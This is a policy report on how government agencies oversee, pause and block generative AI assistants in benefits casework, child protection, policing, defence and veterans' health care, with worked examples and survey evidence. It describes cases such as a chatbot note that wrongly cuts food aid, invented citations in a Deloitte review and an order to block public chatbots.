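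In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. Its chief information officer called some agencies "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office argued that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning supplies a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but said that a summary and recommendation about a candidate will obviously influence who gets the job.

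This argument is sound if officials have time for an independent review. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said in October that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). HHS has also moved to dismiss thousands of employees. An agency that relied on human review to reclassify a tool should reconsider the classification when it loses the reviewers.

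The small number of shutdowns also has an innocent explanation. Agencies had known since March 2024 roughly which practices they would need, and had two years to repair weak tools or drop them. They had already retired about 320 of the uses in the 2025 inventories, or about 9%. Agencies are known to have stopped eight high-impact uses around the deadline or in the following months (four at Veterans Affairs, three at Homeland Security and one at State). That is less than 2% of the 445 high-impact uses, though Labor and NASA may have stopped others. FedScoop reports no official reason for any of the eight, and none of those whose purpose is known concerned benefits.

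### Evidence that would settle it

If agencies reclassified uses to correct honest mistakes, uses with finished safeguards should have lost the label about as often as those with unfinished ones. If agencies were avoiding the duty, uses with unfinished safeguards should have lost it much more often, and mostly just before April. There are too few known cases to tell which explanation is right. The licence plate reader had unfinished safeguards and became a pilot, which looks like avoidance. But Customs and Border Protection had already filled in the safeguard fields for its traveller tool, so it had little to gain from the downgrade.

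Judging the shutdown record would require agencies to publish how often their high-impact tools are wrong and the date and reason for each shutdown. If outside reviewers rechecked a random sample of decisions and found few errors, the low number of shutdowns would suggest that few tools needed to be shut down.

An agency could also measure whether an output is a principal basis for its decisions. Suppose a model flags 400 benefit claims as suspicious. The agency sends all 400 to staff for review, but hides the flag on a random half. In this invented example, staff withhold payment on 60 of the 200 claims with a visible flag and 24 of the 200 without one. Then:

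**(60 − 24) ÷ 60 = 60% of the withheld payments depend on the flag**

The agency could hardly claim that the flag was not a principal basis. If the numbers were 26 and 24, that claim would be much more believable. The test measures only the flag's influence, and some of the extra 36 claims might be fraud that staff would otherwise have missed. It also assumes that staff would review the claims without a flag. If they open a file only because the model flagged it, the agency already knows, without the test, that the flag matters.

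## Generative assistants in casework and the limits of stop procedures

Inventories, waivers and pauses depend on an agency knowing that a model exists. To hide a model's flag from half of its reviewers, the agency must also control what staff see. In informal use, staff use a generative assistant for a task that the agency has not approved, recorded or assessed. For example, a caseworker might tidy up a case note with ChatGPT on a phone, using software that the agency never bought, listed or tested.

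### From a prompt to a smaller food budget

Suppose Leon, who receives food aid, misses two weeks of work with flu. His sister gives him $400 towards his rent, and he reports it to his caseworker, Ruth. Ruth has 11 more calls to make. She types "sister gives 400 rent, was off sick, working again" into a chatbot on her phone and asks for a proper case note. The note includes the sentence "Client receives $400 a month from his sister towards rent." Ruth skims the note and copies it into Leon's file.

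A month later a colleague renews Leon's claim. The colleague has never spoken to Leon, so relies on the note and adds $400 to his monthly income. If food aid falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar of income, Leon loses:

**0.3 × $400 = $120 a month**

The letter tells Leon that his income has gone up. He did receive $400, so he may assume the office is right. Six months later, a third worker finds the $400 in both the note and the last calculation, which now seem to confirm each other.

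Ruth could have made the same mistake without a chatbot, and she would probably say she used it only for the wording. But the chatbot generated the sentence that cut Leon's food aid, and the agency has no record of that.

### The six steps without a record

Leon's case would be hard to detect. Robodebt made the same mistake in thousands of cases, so an adviser who saw several of its letters could suspect the method. Ruth's chatbot may make different mistakes from note to note, such as recording a gift as income in one and leaving out a disability in the next. A reviewer who rechecked Leon's claim from the file alone would find nothing wrong, because the file is consistent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors who check samples of cases from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid program, also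 interview the household again. They could learn that the gift was a single payment, but they would probably blame the caseworker, since nothing in the file mentions a chatbot.

If Ruth's supervisor does find out, the supervisor can tell her to stop. But no inventory names an official responsible for the tool, and the supervisor can't tell whether one or 60 of the office's 100 caseworkers do the same thing. There is also no single output to halt, because each worker has a separate account, perhaps with a different company. If all of them are ordered to stop, some may not realise that the order applies to them. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that everyday software such as grammar checkers now includes generative AI, which makes it harder for government workers to know what counts as unapproved use.

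Even if everyone obeyed the order, Ruth's note would stay in the file. If the third worker used the $400 again when renewing Leon's claim after the order, that would be leakage, and it could recur at every renewal until somebody corrected the note.

Returning to manual work is easier than for most systems. Ruth can write her own notes, as she used to, and nobody's payment has to wait for a replacement system. But she may be slower, and if her managers have given her more cases because she seemed to be coping, they may not understand what caused the new backlog.

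The remedy is the hardest step. Suppose the 100 caseworkers each write 20 notes a week for 50 weeks. A quarter of them use a chatbot for four notes a week, and 2% of those notes contain an error that cuts someone's benefit. Then:

**All notes: 100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000**

**Notes written with a chatbot: 25 × 4 × 50 = 5,000**

**Notes with a harmful error: 0.02 × 5,000 = 100**

Without a log, the office has to check 100,000 notes instead of 5,000 to find the 100, and a reader could not spot Leon's error without ringing him. HMRC was able to restore child benefit in bulk because it knew whose payments it had withheld. Ruth's office could ask staff to identify the notes, and a chatbot account may keep a history, but staff have little reason to volunteer evidence of something they weren't supposed to do.

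Agencies normally test a repaired system before restarting it. Here the office has no system of its own to repair, and the company behind the chatbot may have changed the model since Ruth used it. The office could approve a different tool and start keeping records, which would help with future cases but not with Leon's.

### How many public servants use these tools

Estimates of overall use vary widely. A Hoover Institution survey of American civil servants, developed by Oliver Giesecke, found that a quarter used generative AI for work and one in six used it at least weekly. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The gap may partly reflect differences in timing and countries. The wording also matters, since "AI" covers more than generative assistants.

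Fewer surveys separate approved from unapproved use. In a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells AI tools to professionals, about 27% of government professionals admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% across all industries. The true shares may be higher, because some people presumably did not admit it. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI in their jobs relied on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI. An employer may allow staff to use a public chatbot for some tasks, so the share relying on public tools may include some approved use.

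Informal use seems to be most common where agencies provide no approved tools. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis* reports that 64% of staff at such agencies log in with personal accounts at work and 70% use AI that their managers don't know about. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

*GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on 31 interviews across eight administrations, where civil servants used generative AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues. Interviews can't show how common these uses are, but summarising a report is close to what Ruth did. Some of the centre's researchers also surveyed public managers in seven EU countries. In *GenAI in the shadows*, Boucher, Tangi and colleagues conclude that employees can bring generative AI into a public body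 without the organisation adopting it.

Official counts cover only the AI uses that agencies have adopted. In New Zealand's 2026 count, reported by Digital.govt.nz, agencies listed an average of about nine AI uses each, with 167 in operation in total. A separate survey of public servants there found that only 12% had received training in using AI at work. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University, told the NZ Herald he was struck by how much of the uptake came from employees choosing to experiment.

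None of these figures measures how often chatbot-generated text enters benefit files. The quarter of government professionals who use unsanctioned tools could be using them to write many case notes, or mostly to write emails about meetings.

### What caseworkers do with wrong advice

Agencies usually answer concerns about AI by pointing out that a person checks the result. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

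| Chatbot suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53% to 73% correct | 57% |
| 80% to 93% correct | 73% |
| 96% to 100% correct | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy on average, but a wrong suggestion made them much less likely to answer that question correctly. The researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion for 35 questions. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. On the easy questions, which unaided caseworkers got right 75% of the time, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by more than half.

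These numbers give a rough idea of how good a chatbot has to be before it helps with an easy question. With a correct suggestion, caseworkers got about 85% of easy questions right, and with a wrong one about 30%. If *a* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the chatbot breaks even when:

**85*a* + 30(1 − *a*) = 75, so *a* ≈ 82%**

Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the estimated threshold could be quite inaccurate. A chatbot can be much less accurate on hard questions and still help, because caseworkers working alone answered only 22% of them correctly.

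Real chatbots score close to that threshold on questions of mixed difficulty. Nava, a public benefit corporation and a partner in the study, built a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers that answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It answered 76% correctly on a sample of the questions in open-ended form, which is how a caseworker would ask them. The testing company Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 scored highest on 459 food-aid questions, at about 77%, though newer models may do better. Chatbots presumably score above their average on easy questions, so many would probably still help a little, but caseworkers who already know the answer have little to gain from asking.

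Human review works as a safeguard only if reviewers reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The caseworkers in the experiment were bad at telling them apart. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. They said they followed it about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not change significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference. They also ignored a lot of good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

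The experiment may exaggerate the problem for benefit agencies. Nonprofit caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas the officials who decide food-aid claims specialise and have more training. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up and chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the sample because real caseworkers are distracted too.

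In another respect, the experiment's conditions were too favourable, because participants knew they were reading a chatbot's suggestion and could be sceptical of it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with general users, found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong. The colleague who renewed Leon's claim saw only a note from Ruth, and so had no cue to be sceptical of a chatbot.

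### Michigan's case reader

Michigan, where the unemployment agency's MiDAS system falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, now openly uses generative AI technology in its food-aid programme. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the health and human services department's Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, combines AI with programmed rules. MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building AI applications. It checks cases for possible mistakes before the department pays, and an eligibility specialist decides what to do about any it flags.

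The department could probably stop MiCARA in an afternoon, because it controls the tool as a central service. Payments would not depend on it, since staff can process cases without the extra check. The main drawback would be undetected payment errors. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had completed 17,500 case reads in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports his claim that it caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. That is roughly $100 a read if the tool examined only those 1,500 cases, but about $9 if those were the cases with errors among all 17,500. The department has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

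It is less clear whether the department could trace the people a faulty flag had harmed. If it can count its case reads, it can probably list the cases, but it would also need to know the content of each flag and how the specialist responded. Otherwise the file might show only a changed income figure, much as Leon's did.

Federal officials have anticipated this problem. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to get approval before they use AI in food aid. In its request, a state must summarise how it will audit the technology's individual actions when someone appeals, and how it will monitor the technology's accuracy. A claimant's lawyer could use such an audit record to find out whether a flag had led to a refusal. The memo doesn't explain how to suspend a tool or reopen past cases.

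In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan, in *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asked the department for its application for federal approval, its audit logs and any records of inaccurate results. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. The answer would show whether a specialist has anything to check besides the flag itself.

The department told States Newsroom that it does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases. That statement describes its approved tools but does not show what individual caseworkers do on their phones. An agency with no record of informal use could honestly give the same answer.

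Other states have chosen different kinds of software. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives cases a risk score, and says it has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia expects the same product to be fully in use by early 2027. New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before staff process a case, according to ArcaMax. Government Executive (2026) describes an assistant that answers caseworkers' policy questions with cited sources and leaves the eligibility decision to them. An agency could switch that assistant off and read its log of questions. But unless workers entered a case number with each question, the agency could not tell from the log which claims a wrong answer had affected.

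### False references in the Australian review

Australia's employment department had already paused several penalties for job seekers when it published Deloitte's assurance review of the penalty system in mid-2025. The department had commissioned the review in December 2024, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The review cost about A$440,000. The 237-page report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a Federal Court judgment that did not contain it.

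Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the nonexistent papers and alerted journalists, Fortune (2025) reported. In early October the department published a revised version, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Deloitte had used GPT-4o in early drafting, according to NDTV, and the revision removed or replaced more than a dozen false references.

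Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That may be true, because its main finding, that it could not vouch for the system's decisions, rested more on its examination of the software's rules than on academic papers. But a reader who finds an invented court quotation has good reason to check the rest of the report, and few job seekers could check an analysis of government software.

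The department had commissioned this outside review after its own checks failed. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department caught the false references before publication. If a similar error had appeared in a finding that a penalty was safe to restart, the department might have resumed the penalty on bad evidence.

Rudge could expose the references because the report was public and anyone can look up a citation. Case notes are confidential, so Leon is the only person likely to recognise a false statement in his note, and he may never see it.

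### Can assistants reduce errors and backlogs?

The case for assistants starts with the errors people make without them. The national payment error rate for food aid was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year. Michigan's rose from 9.53% to 9.89%, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. The state's case reader could not have had much effect by then. From October 2027, states with rates of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and Michigan could owe $300 million a year.

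To estimate what AI could save, Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of food-aid cases from 2024 whose errors auditors had already found. In one version, a statistical model picked out risky cases and staff searched them for mistakes. In another, AI flagged specific discrepancies and staff worked through them, starting with the riskiest cases. Under the main assumptions, the first version cost about seven times as much as the second.

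The calculation is easy to follow on a small scale. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be right, that a worker would take five minutes to check one, and that 80% of checks on real errors would lead to a correction. Without flags, a worker would spend ten minutes on each part of a case and correct any errors there half the time. Suppose a third of the parts searched in risky cases contain an error. In an hour, the worker then corrects errors in:

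**With AI flags: 12 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 7.7 places**

**Without flags: 6 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 1 place**

The advantage held under a wide range of other assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood did not test a real AI tool. A tool like this also could not find a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the documents would show it.

Fewer payment errors would not necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions, because the payment error rate includes underpayments and overpayments but not refusals of eligible people. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a flagged application can lower the chance of a payment error while leaving a family without food aid. A state would have to measure wrongful refusals separately to know whether its tool had helped.

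The evidence on backlogs is weaker. In early 2024 the US Department of Agriculture warned 44 governors about poor performance in their food-aid programmes, and Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024) described growing interest in using AI to cope. But in the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without one. A chatbot might save more time in an office where staff would otherwise have to search a long policy manual.

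Nava also tried its chatbot in real work, for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers. About 65% used it, and those with access sent an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week. Use declined over time. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report an average accuracy improvement of 40%. This figure comes from the experiment and is a relative gain, from 49% of questions right to about 70%. Results on whether the chatbot made work less burdensome were inconclusive.

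Nava's chatbot drew only on vetted sources, linked to them, and was designed to flag questions outside its scope. The pilot also kept logs. Ruth's chatbot had none of these features, so its benefits may not match. Still, even the worst suggestions in the experiment raised caseworkers' average accuracy by eight points, and some informal use probably helps claimants. An agency that ended informal use might prevent mistakes like Leon's but cause others, and it couldn't count either kind.

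States could settle much of the argument over approved tools before launch. They already have samples of cases in which auditors have re-interviewed the household and recorded every payment error. A state could run its case reader on the original files, count the errors the reader caught and the correct cases it flagged, and publish both numbers.

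## Attempts to block staff use of generative assistants, 2023 to 2026

A state can test an assistant before approving it, but caseworkers can still open chatbots on their phones that the state has had no chance to test. Some public bodies have therefore tried to stop staff from using such tools altogether. The best-documented attempt began with a child protection case in Victoria, Australia.

### The doll in the court report

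Around September 2023, a worker at Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court was deciding whether a young child needed protection from parents who faced charges of sexual offences, though not against that child. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence of how well the parents supported the child's development.

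The worker's team manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed strange wording and a weak risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, investigated. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the worker's report played down the danger to the child but did not change any decision by the court or the department.

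The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn rough notes into full paragraphs, but denied entering anyone's name. OVIC did not believe this, because colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool, and because someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove every name and put it back afterwards. Nobody could check what the worker had entered, because the department's logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what staff typed there.

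### The search for other cases

Senior staff checked all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year for signs of generative AI use, such as American spelling, overly sophisticated language and praise that didn't fit the facts. They found such signs in 100 cases, in documents including court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The department judged that none of these had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the first report, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

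The 100 is not a count of cases in which somebody used ChatGPT. The unit's work had other weaknesses, so reviewers often couldn't tell a chatbot's mistake from a person's, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Suppose they spotted 70% of the cases with ChatGPT text and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. If *x* is the number of cases with ChatGPT text, then:

**0.7*x* + 0.05(796 − *x*) = 100, so *x* ≈ 93**

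The total would be nearly right, but 35 of the 100 flags would be false and the reviewers would have missed 28 cases. If they wrongly flagged 10% of the rest instead of 5%, *x* would fall to 34.

The department also searched its web logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT site on a work device. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use", and ten replied.

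### An order to block 15 tools

OVIC found serious breaches of the state's privacy principles and issued a compliance notice on 3 September 2024. The notice applied only to child protection staff. It required the department to:

- tell them by 24 September not to use web-based generative text tools for official work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grammarly, by 5 November 2024;
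- scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block those too;
- prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software; and
- report to OVIC every six months on how well these measures worked.

The department had to keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026, and failing to comply would have been a criminal offence.

Until then the department had relied on written guidance issued in October 2023, about a month after the false report. The guidance told staff to avoid generative AI for child protection queries, but also to weigh the benefits and risks themselves. OVIC thought the risks in child protection were too great "to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

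The department could already block websites, but OVIC saw no evidence that it had blocked any generative AI tool. The department knew of the false report by December 2023 at the latest, about nine months before OVIC ordered a step that the department could have taken itself.

The public still can't tell whether the blocks worked. The department's fourth and last progress report to OVIC was due on 3 September 2026, but OVIC does not seem to have published any of them. The case summary in OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes the order but not its results. Neither OVIC nor the department seems to have announced what, if anything, replaced the order when it expired in November.

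### How a block works and what gets past it

When someone types a chatbot's web address into a browser, the computer looks up the site's numeric address in a directory called the domain name system and connects to it. An agency can stop the directory on its network from returning the numeric address, or set its firewall to block the connection. OVIC required the department to use one or both of these methods. Both block harmless uses, such as looking for a synonym, along with risky ones, such as pasting in a child's history.

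A more selective filter blocks only uploads that contain a listed keyword, as Fortinet's firewall manual *Block ChatGPT using keywords and FQDN* explains. The firewall has to decrypt the traffic first, so each computer needs a certificate that makes it trust the firewall. An agency could presumably use the same method to record what staff typed. In Victoria, nobody could find that out. A keyword filter would probably have missed Ruth's prompt about the $400 from Leon's sister, because the prompt contained no name or case number.

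| Method | What the agency does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Web filter | Refuses connections to listed sites | Phones on mobile data, and sites not yet on the list |
| Account removal | Turns off an assistant it supplies | Public chatbots and personal accounts |
| Device control | Limits which programs its computers can run | Personal devices, and AI features in permitted programs |
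| Contract | Ends or forbids the use of a supplier | Free accounts, and the supplier's model inside another company's product |

Personal phones are probably the largest gap. OVIC's ban on official use applied on any device, but the department's filter can't reach a phone that isn't on its network. Assistants built into office software are also a problem, because an agency can't block a whole word processor to remove one feature. That is presumably why OVIC dealt with Microsoft 365 Copilot separately. OVIC also exempted generative features in common search engines, so workers could probably still get AI-generated answers from an ordinary search.

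### West Midlands Police turns off Copilot

In November 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended that they get no tickets. An intelligence document behind the recommendation referred to disorder at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The reference came from Microsoft's Copilot.

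Craig Guildford, the chief constable, repeatedly told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted weeks later that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Anyone could have found that the match was fictional by checking a fixture list, but tracing the source of the false item was evidently harder, even for the head of the force.

Guildford retired in January 2026. On his first day in office, the acting chief constable turned off Copilot across the force. Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* quotes his conditions for turning it back on: he had to be satisfied with the conclusion of the case, and the force needed broader policy and guidelines. The first condition could take a long time to meet, since the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other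 officers and a staff member.

The force stopped using Copilot very quickly once somebody decided to, because it controlled its own accounts. But Copilot was only part of the problem. The police inspectorate found that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Officers looking for reasons to support a ban might accept a false item from a website as readily as one from Copilot. More than 20 other police forces kept using Copilot, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*.

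### The US order to remove Anthropic's products

A government can also ban a single supplier's products. In 2026 the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, ordered the removal of the AI company Anthropic's products, including its model Claude. The order followed a dispute over contract terms, not a mistake in Claude's output. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for building autonomous weapons. The department wanted wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion.

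| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the department's terms |
| 3 March | The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders removal "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to pause the designation |
| 27 August | A judge in California overturns a separate designation under another law |
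| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the first designation by two votes to one |

The department argued that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused tasks the department considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority of the appeals court sided with the department, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

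In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. The two rulings do not conflict because they concern different designations under different laws. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had also planned to end the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic, but that a California judge had blocked that wider ban by early April. Removal therefore went ahead under the designation that the Washington court had left in place.

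It is less clear how much of Claude the department has removed. On 25 September, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing the models, which suggests the work was unfinished three weeks after the 180 days ended. The article gives no figure.

West Midlands Police took a day to do something similar, but it only had to block its own staff's access. The Defense Department also had to deal with contractors that used Claude in their work for it. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses. An agency with a complete list of its uses of Claude would have had other options, such as keeping it for unimportant tasks while replacing it elsewhere.

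### Approved assistants at Veterans Affairs

Some agencies supply their own assistants to give staff less reason to use public ones. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, offers two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An agency should be able to oversee these tools much more easily than a chatbot on someone's phone.

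The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had no means of measuring how much clinical work staff did with the tools. The auditors did find an internal app in which staff had shared 135 prompts. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

VA had not labelled VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so it did not apply the safeguards that OMB requires for such AI. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines. The auditors rejected the comparison because search engines link to existing pages, whereas these tools write new text. They also pointed out that VA did label Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, and that most of the shared clinical prompts for the other two tools did a similar job. The safeguards that VA reported for the April 2026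 deadline therefore presumably did not cover VA GPT or Copilot Chat.

The auditors searched the reporting system for medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. It seems unlikely that the assistants had played no part in any errors. In one study that the auditors cite, 1.5% of the text in AI-written clinical notes was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The reporting form had no category for AI, and a safety manager might record what happened to the patient without knowing that an assistant had drafted the note.

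Patient records did not mark which text an assistant had written. VA could probably switch off VA GPT within a day, but it would then have no reliable way to find the notes that VA GPT had helped to write. Although VA GPT was an approved tool, it left VA with the same problem that Ruth's chatbot left her office.

VA's inspector general warned the department of the danger in January 2026, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. VA then added patient safety staff to a committee that assesses AI and planned an AI category in the reporting system. In May it agreed to write guidance on clinical use, with testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse. The target date is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, and VA has not said it will pause the tools in the meantime.

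### Ban, approved tool or rules by task

A ban makes the most sense where an error in a report could leave a child in danger and staff can still write reports themselves. It also keeps some personal information from leaving the agency. But there seem to be no published figures showing that a ban reduces use. Surveys suggest that informal use is most common where agencies offer no approved tool, so a ban by itself may just lead staff to use the assistants on their personal phones.

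Victoria's department could test whether its block on ChatGPT worked by giving reviewers a mixture of files from before and after November 2024, with the dates hidden, and asking them to look for the same signs as before. If the share of flagged cases fell from about 13% in the earlier files to 5% in the later ones, the block probably worked. If the share did not change, either staff had switched to their phones or these were never reliable signs of ChatGPT use.

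The evidence for approved tools with logging is a little better, though it comes mostly from small trials such as Nava's in Los Angeles. VA's experience shows that approval alone does not make errors traceable. Even a full log of prompts would not show which sentences a doctor kept. To record that, the assistant would have to work inside the records system and mark its own text when someone saved it. The Anthropic dispute shows another risk, since an agency that builds its work around one supplier may need months to leave.

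Rules that restrict AI by task let an agency keep the safer uses. OVIC never called for a government-wide ban, and in March 2025 it issued guidance on how Victorian public bodies might use generative AI, according to Maddocks' *OVIC’s updated resources for use of GenAI tools* (2025). Australia's national privacy regulator, the OAIC, moved from using no AI to a set of declared uses in October 2026. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, which relies on an AI model to summarise official statements, lists summarising and sorting data among those uses. The OAIC has also set up a register of uses and promised not to let AI make statutory or administrative decisions.

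It is too early to know how well the OAIC's rules work, and the Victorian guidance came too late to prevent the false court report. The promise about decisions would not have stopped Ruth, because a colleague made the decision about Leon and she used the chatbot only to word a note. A rule for benefit offices would do more good if it covered any document that a later official will treat as fact.

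VA's auditors followed stricter rules when they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for their own review. Colleagues checked the prompts beforehand, and the team compared the output with the original material and disclosed all of this in the published report. A caseworker with 11 more calls to make may not have time for such checks.
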